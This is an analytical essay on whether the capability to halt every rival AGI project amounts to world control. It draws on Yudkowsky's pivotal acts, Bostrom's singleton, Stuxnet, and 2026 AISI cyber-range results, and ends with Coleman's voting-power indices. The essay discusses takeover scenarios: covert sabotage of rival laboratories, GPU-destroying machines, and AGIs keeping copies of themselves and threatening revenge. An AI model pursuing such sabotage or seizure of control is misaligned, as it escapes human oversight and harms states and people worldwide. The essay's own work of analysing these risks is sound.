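# Whether the capability to perform a pivotal act already amounts to world control

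## Pivotal acts, decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects with advanced artificial intelligence. In the most discussed example, the first group to build a controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) uses it to stop every other AGI project on Earth and keep them stopped.

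People who first encounter the idea of a pivotal act often take it to be a plan for world takeover, and its defenders tend to answer that the act is narrower than that. Both sides are mostly discussing what a group would do, but a separate question is whether being able to do it already amounts to control. Some would say that a group that could halt all its rivals tomorrow controls the world even if it leaves them alone, perhaps for good. Whether they are right depends partly on the meaning of two other terms, "decisive strategic advantage" and "singleton", both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

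### Why anyone would want to stop every other project

*AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the risks of AI, lists reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. One is that even if a laboratory builds an AGI that does what its operators want and harms nobody, another laboratory may still build one that nobody can control.

He expects that about two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will have the same ability, because GPUs, the chips on which AI systems train and run, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. An agreement among all the big players to hold back would only delay the danger, he argues, unless progress in hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. Building something weak and harmless would not help either. He compares it to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to prevent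 Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must do something big enough to keep everyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which would require nanomachines that could find and destroy the chips. He does not advocate this, but chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He writes that "There are no pivotal weak acts" and doubts that anything much gentler would be enough.

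Some of the argument's premises are asserted without support. The figures of two years and five actors, for example, are round numbers with no derivation. If alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) turns out to be fairly easy, the next five actors will probably manage it too, leaving little for a pivotal act to prevent. If governments can enforce rules on AI development, the leading laboratory need not be the one to act.

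A commenter under Mayer's *Pivotal Acts Might not be What You Think they are* (2023), a forum post defending the concept, objects to the word "act", because if AI takes months or longer to reach its final level, people and AI systems could reduce the risk through many small steps. Mayer replies that any series of steps can be called a single plan, and that the concept doesn't require suddenness. That seems right, though it makes the concept much less dramatic than the GPU example suggests.

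If unsafe AGI is lethal and rivals are close behind, it is hard to avoid concluding that a safe AGI that leaves those rivals alone delays disaster by only a few months.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles, defines the term much more broadly than stopping rivals. It covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon is meant to narrow the definition, because people can nearly always find some strained chain of influence linking a favourite project to the fate of humanity. The entry therefore requires an event that changes the situation by itself, which excludes curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market.

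Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a card game. The aces are superintelligences (AI systems far beyond human ability), red for good and black for bad, and dealing continues until an ace turns up or another card stops the game. A card that shifts the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from being drawn counts as enormously significant but "not necessarily good". Of these cards, the joker most resembles a permanent worldwide halt to superintelligence development.

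Until late 2021, "pivotal" events included disasters, so an AI that wiped out humanity was as pivotal as one that saved it. Researchers repeatedly found that they had no precise term for the good events alone, so they narrowed "pivotal" to good events that "upset the current gameboard" and called the disasters existential catastrophes. Posts from before the change may use the word for either kind of event.

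Even in the newer sense, many pivotal acts leave rivals untouched. In Arbital's main example, an AI can build molecular machinery, but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then upload fifty researchers, who think 10,000 times faster than before, so a century of research takes them less than four days.

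In this story, every other AGI project carries on as before, and the fifty researchers may still fail to solve alignment. The event is pivotal because it gives them decades or centuries to check their work, when by default they would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Mayer offers a stranger case, an article that spreads widely and explains alignment so clearly that no one who reads it would build a dangerous AGI by accident. Its author would need only an internet connection to publish it and would have no power over anyone.

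Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes halting rivals, described as preventing "the origin of all hostile superintelligences", in the best case only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies separately, among borderline cases. The entry therefore does not treat stopping dangerous AI and governing the world as the same thing, though it gives no argument for separating them.

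Many writers use "pivotal act" in the narrower sense. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, credits Yudkowsky with coining the term and explains it as using an aligned AI to unilaterally halt all competing projects. In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Andrew Critch argues that a team planning such an act would come under pressure to act rashly, and he has in mind acts that "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". From here on, "pivotal act" means stopping every rival AGI project.

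A rival-halting capability is the ability to perform a pivotal act, meaning the ability to stop every other AGI project and keep it stopped, whether or not the holder ever uses it. The halt has to last because, as another commenter under Mayer's post points out, if an AI melted all the world's GPUs once and then shut down, people would build more.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to achieve complete world domination. He treats whether the holder would use this advantage as a separate question, but Pimpale would include willingness to use it in the definition.

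The definition of a decisive strategic advantage specifies the result but not the means. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes the advantage as military superiority great enough to effectively take over the world. It lists as unanswered questions what such an advantage would look like and whether propaganda, persuasion or economic power could provide it without violence.

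Other writers set different thresholds for decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a very strict one, under which the holder must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the threshold depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A fuller version of the entry warns that domination may require much more than threatening destruction. This also applies to AGI projects, since wrecking them may take far less than ruling the people who run them.

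This vocabulary is used mostly by people who think about rivalry between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the belief that powerful AI can yield such an advantage as one of three main positions in the current debate. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* has widely influenced American policy discussion, as claiming that a lead of mere months could be decisive because of the power it gives the leader. Yudkowsky also counts in months, but he is measuring how long the leader has before others can do the same damage.

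Nobody knows whether any project will get that far ahead. Pimpale argues that a decisive lead is less likely with today's kind of AI, because it needs lengthy training and would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, with several projects advancing side by side. The question about world control arises only if somebody does gain the capability to perform a pivotal act.

### The singleton

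The singleton is the oldest of the three ideas. Bostrom first raised it in informal remarks in 2002, then wrote a short paper on it in 2005, which a journal published in 2006. In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level".

He names two powers that such an agency would have:

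1. the ability to prevent any threat, whether it comes from inside or outside, to "its own existence and supremacy";
2. "the ability to exert effective control over major features of its domain", for which his examples are taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom explicitly uses "singleton" to mean something broader than a world government, though readers often take it to mean one and Pimpale glosses it as a permanent one. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. It might contain a great variety of independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might maintain a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom thinks a singleton might achieve permanence, but his definition doesn't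 require it. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

Because of that last point, the definition supports a yes answer more than it first seems to. A body that only prevented dangerous AI, and that nobody noticed on an ordinary day, sounds a little like Bostrom's quiet machine. But his machine has both powers and chooses to use them sparingly, while a group able to halt its rivals may have only that one ability.

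### Why the definitions do not decide the matter

Anyone able to dominate the whole world can also stop its AGI projects, so hardly anybody would dispute that a decisive strategic advantage includes the capability to halt rivals. The dispute is over whether the capability to halt rivals amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. The phrase "complete world domination" does not settle this, because it does not mention AGI projects, and an actor able to stop them might or might not also be able to win a war or set a border.

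The singleton's first power, to prevent any threat to its supremacy, is a closer match. A rival's AGI is an obvious threat, perhaps the greatest one, but armies and domestic revolts are threats too. The second power is control over major features of the world. The development of AGI may well be one such feature, especially if the economy comes to run on it, but the definition refers to features in the plural. However, it mentions taxation and territory only as examples, so it does not strictly rule out a holder of the capability who controls neither.

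Bostrom comes closest to the question in a remark about technological leads. He writes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, particularly in technologies essential to its security. He calls a singleton "a plausible outcome" of many scenarios of this kind. This links a decisive lead to a singleton but does not equate them, since the outcome would come later and might not happen.

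The answer depends on how decisive strategic advantage is defined. Pimpale defines it as the ability, with the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own development. By that definition, being able to stop rivals from building AGI is close to a decisive strategic advantage, and falls short only because it may not extend to stronger technology in general.

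A commenter under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, went further and proposed a "specialist" singleton that could restrain certain evolutionary pressures and do nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that it would not be very important and that he was not sure what it would even mean. Redefining terms this way mostly shifts the disagreement to the new definitions. Someone who doubts that the capability is world control will then doubt that a "singleton" or a "decisive" advantage, in the new sense, amounts to world control.

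### Four routes to the answer yes

If the capability to perform a pivotal act does amount to world control, that must be because of something about the world or about power. People give four arguments that it does.

- **Prerequisites:** to guarantee that no misaligned AGI ever arises, Mayer argues, one must constrain the state of the whole world, so whoever can do it must already have a great deal of control over the world.
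- **Consequences:** an actor that can permanently halt its rivals' attacks and technology while its own technology advances will, as Pimpale puts the case, eventually come to dominate them.
- **Unused power:** someone who could take control at will has power already, much as an early passage by Yudkowsky, quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credits the first self-improving superhuman AI with nearly absolute power "at least in potential".
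- **Reactions:** once others know of the capability they will give way to it, since, as Pimpale notes of weapons that a state can reveal and still use, the mere threat can make rivals back down.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. For instance, if the holder keeps its capability secret, nobody defers to it, but the argument from prerequisites is just as strong.

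## What it takes to halt every rival AGI project and keep it halted

According to the argument from prerequisites, stopping every rival AGI project takes so much control that any group able to do it must already control the world. Judging this argument means examining three requirements. The first is reach, the ability to stop every project, wherever it is and whoever runs it. The second is duration, because the projects must stay stopped even though their owners will want to restart them. The third is survival, because the halt must withstand any response from governments, which will own some of the projects and care a great deal about others.

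An actor can meet one of the three requirements without meeting the others. A cyberattack that wiped the computers of every AI laboratory in one night would have reach, but it would lack duration if the laboratories restored their backups within a week. The argument from prerequisites works only if meeting all three requires something like supremacy over the world's armed forces, or equally sweeping control.

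### Reach

Suppose a group has 20 rivals and the same independent chance, p, of stopping each one. Its chance of stopping all of them is p²⁰. If p is 95%, the group stops all 20 only 36% of the time, and on average one project continues. If p is 99%, it stops them all 82% of the time. For a 90% chance of stopping all 20, p must be about 99.5%.

The number of rivals matters as much as the quality of the attack. Yudkowsky's guess of five followers gives much better odds than a world with fifty serious projects:

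| Chance of stopping each project | All of 5 rivals | All of 20 rivals | All of 50 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | over 99% | 98% | 95% |

These figures only illustrate the problem, since nobody has measured the chance of stopping even one AGI project. Assuming independence could also make the estimate too low or too high. If all 20 projects run on the same chips and the group has found one flaw in those chips, the attempts succeed or fail together, and the chance of stopping everyone rises towards the chance of stopping one. But if the group attacks its rivals one after another, the early attacks warn the remaining projects, which could make them harder to stop.

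Retrying helps a lot if the group can see which attempts failed. If each attempt has a 95% chance of halting a project, two attempts raise the chance to 99.75% for each project and about 95% for all 20, provided the surviving projects have not moved or hardened their machines in between.

The 82% also depends on the group having a complete list of targets. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the group doesn't know about some project, most likely a secret military laboratory, the figure drops to 74%, and a better weapon would not remove that risk.

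A commenter under *Pivotal Act Intentions*, who has experience building hardware and software, lists practical obstacles to halting every rival project by hacking. Some rivals will keep their machines off the internet. Rivals also run different operating systems and private versions of common software, so no single exploit will work on all of them. Careful companies keep backups off site and spare chips in storerooms, where a hacker cannot reach them. Software that makes a chip misbehave usually will not destroy it. Famous break-ins at large companies are a poor guide because a pivotal act has to work against everybody. The commenter's main example is Stuxnet.

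### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is malicious software built to attack Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of centrifuges. It is the best real comparison available for halting a rival AGI project, because its makers used software to break physical machines in a project that a state was determined to continue.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked out the damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the plant's peak of 8,692. Perhaps a tenth of centrifuges of this type break in an ordinary year, but this many breaking in so short a time was more than expected.

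The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so the software had to get in on a removable drive, possibly carried by an employee who knew nothing about it. It commanded the motors to speed up for 15 minutes towards a speed at which the rotors would probably fly apart. About four weeks later it commanded them to slow almost to a standstill over 50 minutes, then brought them back up. It also shut off the warnings to the operators.

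Even so, the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking and then held steady, though well below what the machines should have produced. Albright and colleagues judge that the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted a limited setback that the operators would struggle to explain. The three also say the breakage may have had other causes, such as badly made parts.

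A later report from the same Institute for Science and International Security (2011) is more definite that Stuxnet destroyed the 1,000 machines and led Iran to switch off many more. By one measure of efficiency, though, the plant had recovered to about its pre-infection level by autumn 2011. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, however, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran overall.

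So far this supports the commenter. The attackers targeted one site and knew its equipment in great detail, yet they broke only about a tenth of the machines. Completely disabling 20 sites looks much harder.

Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) complicates that reading. He analyzed the attack code and found that its makers had taken care to avoid catastrophic damage. An early version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and monitored it closely, apparently so that it could stop before hundreds of machines broke at once, which would have exposed the operation. He thinks the attackers could have destroyed the plant but chose to cause limited damage from time to time instead. If he is right, the figure of one tenth reflects how much damage they wanted, and we can learn little from Stuxnet about the most that sabotage can do.

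Langner's explanation of why the attackers held back matters more for halting AGI. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, and it could make them faster than they broke. Langner estimates that destroying every running machine at once would have set Iran back no more than two years, about the same delay he credits to the slow campaign. He adds that Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still got the bomb.

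Even if the attackers had reached every centrifuge at Natanz, that would not have been enough to keep enrichment halted, because the Iranians had spares, a factory and, above all, the knowledge to build more.

### Duration

In the strict sense of *pivotal act*, halting rival projects for a few years or decades is not enough. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to people who stretch the term to cover things that only delay AGI by that long. On that view, a Stuxnet for AI that set every rival back two years would not count, however thorough it was.

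If the rivals rebuild, the group can attack again, but the more often it has to, the less likely it is to succeed every time. With a 99% chance of stopping each of the 20 projects in every round, it has an 82% chance of stopping all of them once, a 67% chance of doing so twice, and about a 13% chance of doing so once a year for ten years. The rivals will also learn from each attack to spread out their machines, hide them better and copy their work to more places.

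AI chips are much harder to make than Iran's centrifuges, which followed an obsolete design from around 1970. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so destroying the factories as well as the chips would delay rivals by more than two years, perhaps much more. But any surviving researchers would keep what they know, and better algorithms would let them do more with fewer or older chips, making a halt on chips less effective.

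A lasting halt therefore looks like policing. The holder has to detect every new project, wherever it starts, and shut it down before it gets far. That may take less violence than the first strike, but it takes far more information. The holder would have to know roughly what all the large computers in the world are doing, including those in military buildings, and keep track of this even once people had strong reasons to deceive it.

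### Whether the team must become a world government

A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* asks what the team is supposed to do the day after it melts the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on as before, in a more hostile and hurried world. To prevent that, the team needs an AI that can defeat every country's armed forces. Somebody also has to keep society from collapsing after the shock, so the team must either become the government or persuade existing governments to support its plans.

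The reader concludes that any real pivotal act turns the team that performs it into a world government backed by an AGI. An AI able to do all that safely would hardly be easier to build than one that completely shared human values. That would defeat the purpose, because people proposed pivotal acts partly as something a more limited AI could do.

This is the most direct statement of the argument from prerequisites, and it is a good argument against the crude version of the plan. But it depends on several steps, each of which could be disputed. Governments have to know who did it and respond with force, the force has to be able to hurt the team, and hurting the team has to end the halt. The last step, from winning the war to running the world, is the weakest. Stopping people from building AGI doesn't obviously require collecting their taxes or running their courts, and a victorious team could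 leave those to existing governments.

One of Critch's critics, who defends unilateral acts, accepts that the halt must last beyond the first strike but denies that the team must beat the world's armies. He suggests two ways to avoid fighting them, though he doesn't claim that either is realistic. An AGI might produce propaganda so persuasive that governments never turn on its makers. Or it might build tiny machines that are extremely hard to eradicate and do almost nothing except destroy GPUs.

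Persuading governments to agree to the halt would avoid war, since they would then have no reason to retaliate. The reader who raised the problem of war replies that this is world government by another route. That is partly right, because a group able to change every government's mind about one of the world's most valuable technologies could presumably change their minds about other things. But it depends on how the AI persuades them. If it only finds true and convincing arguments that AGI is dangerous, its skill may not extend to persuading them to give up territory. If it can make people believe whatever its operators like, the group has something close to world control, even without interfering with rivals' hardware.

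Honest persuasion has a poor record on similar questions. Several people in the same discussion point out that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, although its danger is much easier to see than AGI's and far less money is at stake. The engineer who raised Stuxnet doubts that a US media campaign could close a state programme in China.

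The machines are a more interesting suggestion because they block a different step. If they keep working after their makers are dead or in prison, retaliating against the team would not end the halt. The objection in the thread is that people would find ways round the machines' definition of a GPU. That seems likely if mechanically minded people had years to try. To prevent it, the swarm would have to recognise any computer good enough for AGI and keep up as designs changed, which would take a fair amount of intelligence. It would also have to resist every government's attempts to clear it out, so in a sense it would have defeated their armies, though only on this one matter.

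In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch wants many actors to bring about the change instead of one. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it in their own territory. He thinks the process would be both safer and easier, since nobody would have to fear one laboratory's plans for everyone else.

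In a scathing reply, Yudkowsky asks about the global dictatorship that will run the pulse devices, how it will monitor every computer, and what violence it will use on countries that refuse. He says he chose "burn all GPUs" as an example to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a proposal can sound gentler just by being vague. Another commenter asks what the system does if it is in the United States and the suspected rogue AI is in China or Russia.

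Both of them are right that the hard case is a country that refuses, but they go too far in treating it as the only case. A government that agrees can enforce the rules with its own police, without an outside army. The need for force depends on who refuses. One small holdout calls for sanctions or at worst a local war. If the holdout is a nuclear power, the coalition faces the same problem as the lone team.

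### What "no weak act" does and doesn't establish

People often support the world-government argument with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists. A weak pivotal act, in his sense, is one that an AI could perform while weak enough to be safe for that reason alone, that would stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that people could not already do without the AI. He thinks no such act exists because preventing any other AGI from coming into existence takes a lot of power, and a system with that much power is dangerous.

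Critch agrees with the passage but draws the opposite lesson. He thinks nobody should try to achieve a pivotal outcome alone, because so much power in one place is unsafe.

The passage supports a claim about the AI. "Weak" there describes what the system can do, and so how badly it could go wrong, not how much power its operators hold. Nanomachines that hunt for chips would take an extremely capable AI to design, but the group that owned it might still have no army and no wish for one. So someone can accept that no weak act exists without accepting that a group able to perform a strong one rules the world. The lack of a weak act does narrow the gap between the two, since an AI able to design such machines could probably design weapons too. The next section, on what an AGI monopoly leads to, covers how far such skill extends to other areas.

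### Surviving retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the hardest threat to survive. A state has a second strike if it can still retaliate devastatingly after being attacked first, usually because some of its missiles are on submarines that nobody can find. In another discussion of pivotal acts, a commenter uses this to dispute the claim that no defence can hold against a superintelligence. He argues that the United States and Russia, though hostile, already have a kind of unbreakable defence against each other, because neither could be certain of destroying all of the other's weapons. He suggests that AGIs could do the same by keeping many copies of themselves and promising revenge.

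The calculation from the section on reach also applies here, but now it favours the defender. Suppose a state keeps ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each. The attacker sinks all ten only about 60% of the time. Otherwise at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. A rational group would need a much better than 95% chance of sinking each submarine, against every nuclear state that might retaliate, before attacking.

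Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do so much better. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* treats submarines as one stage in a series of measures and countermeasures, and suggests that machine learning could make them useless by locating them. Second strikes would then be possible only until somebody built a good enough detector. The commenter's critics also doubt that AGIs would deter each other as governments do, because an AGI can send backups of itself into space and may not care about anything on Earth that an enemy could threaten. But a human team that lives in a city does care about such threats, as do its neighbours and its government.

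*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* also argues that a pre-emptive act would be necessary only if some way of fighting favours the attacker, or the cleverer side over the one with more resources, and is cheap or quiet enough that a worldwide ban on it would fail. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they need scarce uranium and large industrial plants, so only about nine countries have them. The essay predicts that AI will sooner or later find something worse, because an aggressor can pick whichever line of attack works best while a defender must cover them all. A footnote gives a reader's objection that, by this reasoning, Russia should have demolished Ukraine easily, since it had many avenues of attack to choose from.

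The essay does not spell out the difficulty these conditions create for a group trying to halt its rivals. If attack is easy for everyone, the group can hit its rivals, but the rivals' governments can also hit the group. If defence is easy for everyone, the group is safe, but so are the projects it wants to stop. To stop those projects and survive, the group must be able to overcome other states' defences and withstand their attacks. Having that advantage over every state on Earth is close to what people ordinarily mean by military supremacy.

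The group might not need a defense against retaliation if it acted so covertly that nobody knew whom to hit back. Governments might also be able to retaliate but decide against it, because few leaders would start a nuclear war over broken chips. But a capability that depends on their restraint is unreliable, and a government that saw the group developing it might attack first.

### How far the systems of 2026 are from this

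The best public evidence concerns hacking, where AI systems have improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

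The models began with network access but no login, and had to obtain the credentials that control the Windows machines in the company's research division without being told how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, 20 such attacks would cost under $3,400. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that models solved it the first time the institute used it.

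OpenAI had already given its own warning in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a threshold in OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities.

The Zero Energy result is impressive but incomplete evidence about reach. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, but that hardly matters here, because a group attacking its rivals with its own AI would do the same. The other caveats do matter. According to Help Net Security, the network had automated protection but no security staff and no one to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows's stronger protections was off for technical reasons. A badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

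Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

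Leading AI laboratories have security teams and can use their own models for defence. Controlling some Windows machines also falls well short of stopping a project, which would mean destroying the trained models, every backup, and preferably the hardware. The Zero Energy test is not evidence about duration or survival. A group with GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards could probably do a great deal of damage to poorly defended organisations, but it could not fight a determined state or keep it from restarting its project.

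Another obstacle is that the leading developers may be only a few months apart. An Anthropic model passed AISI's easier test first, and eight months later two OpenAI models had passed the harder one. AISI expects to run other companies' models on the harder test but has not yet published results for them, so it is unclear how far ahead OpenAI is, if at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows how much can change between one OpenAI generation and the next. But a lead of a few months gives little protection to a plan that takes months to carry out, and a rival a few months behind can use its own models to find and fix the same vulnerabilities.

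### Which versions need military supremacy

Openly striking every rival, then openly enforcing the halt against states that object, does require a decisive strategic advantage. The group would have to disarm or withstand several nuclear powers and keep doing so as they looked for ways to recover. The argument from prerequisites succeeds for this version, because a group that could do this would have that advantage before it acted. The commenter's further claim, that the group must also govern, doesn't follow, though nobody could stop it from governing.

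Secret sabotage is different because a group that nobody can identify doesn't have to defeat an army. But it is hard to keep secret for long. According to Langner, somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-checking service in 2007, and no one understood what it was. Researchers recognized it in 2010, after the attackers had switched to a noisier version. Three years is a long time to hide an operation of that size, but far too short for a permanent halt. If twenty projects kept failing for no visible reason, people would also become suspicious, particularly of the one laboratory whose machines still worked. Covert sabotage can therefore work without supremacy for a while, but the longer the halt has to last, the more the group will need another way to enforce it once the sabotage is discovered.

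Self-sustaining machines that destroy AI hardware would give their makers partial world control. The makers would not need to win a war or even survive one. But no government could remove the machines from its own territory, so each would lose real sovereignty, though only over AI hardware. If building such machines takes an AI that could also build weapons, the makers could probably achieve supremacy too, though they would not need it to halt rivals.

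A halt that rests on agreement does not require supremacy over the states that agree. The coalition holds the capability, and a laboratory that proposed the plan or supplied the monitoring software would hold very little of it, because the governments could withdraw. The United States and China together could presumably shut down most of the world's large AI projects with laws they already have the power to pass and enforce at home, and neither would control the other as a result. They would need overwhelming force only if another nuclear state refused to join.

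## Whether blocking AGI projects gives control over everything else

Suppose a group has the narrowest capability that could still block AGI projects. It owns self-sustaining machines that can destroy AI hardware anywhere and that no government can clear out of its territory. The group has no army, no other new weapon and no unusual skill at persuasion, and it hasn't switched the machines on. It meets the requirements of reach, duration and survival without military supremacy, so the argument from prerequisites doesn't show that it already controls the world.

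### The first day

A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, but the group's machines can only stop rival laboratories from finishing an AGI. They can't stop the police from arresting the group's whole team, a government from nationalising its laboratory or an employee from stealing the controls. Rulers usually lose power to ordinary threats like these, and the group is as exposed to them as any other company.

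A singleton also has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The group can't raise a tax or move a border. If a country defies it, the group can only deny that country AGI. This does the country little harm at first, because it has no AGI yet and its farms, factories and armies work as before.

Whether blocking AGI projects gives a group control over everything else depends a good deal on how it blocks them. Banks, hospitals and armies may use some of the same chips as AI laboratories, so a group able to destroy those chips could threaten any country with the loss of whatever runs on them. Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" has this side effect, but a monitoring system that only shuts down very large training runs doesn't. The claim that halting rivals amounts to control is therefore harder to defend for the monitoring system.

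### Preventing and initiating

The power to stop things is different from the power to make things happen, and the sociologist James Coleman found a way to measure each. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a RAND paper with a final version in 1971, analysed the power that voting rules give to the members of a body. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, argues against the common view among later writers that Coleman's measures restate the better-known Banzhaf index. The power to prevent and the power to initiate are equal when a simple majority decides, but they differ when the rules require a larger majority.

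Take a body with n members, each of whom votes for or against a proposal. The votes can fall in 2ⁿ ways, and Coleman counts each way once. Let W be the number of ways in which the proposal passes. Let S be the number of those that would fail if one particular member changed sides. Then:

- the member's power to prevent action is S / W, the share of passing votes that the member could defeat;
- the member's power to initiate action is S / (2ⁿ − W), the share of failing votes that the member could rescue;
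- the power of the whole body to act is W / 2ⁿ.

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, so its yes-or-no votes can fall in 32,768 ways. A resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It therefore needs at least four of the ten elected members, and there are 848 ways to choose them. The council can act in 848 of the 32,768 cases, or 2.59%. *Squaring the circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) gives the same figure for the council's power to act.

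Each permanent member belongs to all 848 winning combinations and could defeat any of them. Its power to prevent is 848/848, or 1, and its power to initiate is 848/31,920, or about 2.7%. An elected member makes the difference only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which happens in 84 ways.

| | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
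|---|---|---|
| Permanent member | 100% | 2.7% |
| Elected member | 9.9% | 0.26% |
| Dictator, in any body | 100% | 100% |

Leech points out that total power to prevent decisions doesn't make anyone a dictator. He gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions but doesn't let it push decisions through.

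These percentages describe the rules and don't predict how states will vote. The calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely and counts an abstention by a permanent member as a veto, though in practice it isn't one. Hosli and colleagues repeated the calculation with realistic correlations among the five permanent members and found almost no change, partly because the western three and the Russian-Chinese pair pull in opposite directions. Comparisons between members are less reliable. Abe (2026) notes in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected one by one index, 10 times by another and 2.5 times by a third. But those indices are comparing different members, while the difference between preventing and initiating lies within a single member's powers.

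The council's history shows the same difference. The Soviet Union used its veto the most but was the member least able to get the council to do what it wanted. Hosli and colleagues quote a count by Russett and others in which the Soviet Union cast 105 vetoes up to 1970, while the United States never needed to cast one because it could rally enough votes to keep proposals it disliked from passing.

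Coleman's measures also describe the AGI race before anyone can halt it. In one of his examples, any farmer along a stream can pollute it without the others' agreement, so each has a power to initiate of 1 and hardly any power to prevent. Similarly, if 21 projects could each build a dangerous AGI, each would have a power to prevent of about one in two million. If one project gains the ability to halt its rivals, its power to prevent rises to 1, and it can still build an AGI of its own. It then has full power to initiate and to prevent on the single matter of whether the world contains an AGI, which makes it a dictator on that matter in Coleman's sense.

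On other matters the group has whatever influence it had before. A parliament setting next year's income tax doesn't need its consent.

A veto can give its holder more influence than the formal scores suggest, though. Hosli and colleagues describe a "hidden veto", in which a permanent member privately signals that it would block something, and the others change the text or drop the subject. In 2004 France drafted a resolution on children in armed conflict. Britain and Russia objected because the report it was based on listed Northern Ireland and Chechnya among the places affected. The council changed "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern" and passed the resolution unanimously. Elected members may also avoid raising topics they expect a permanent member to veto.

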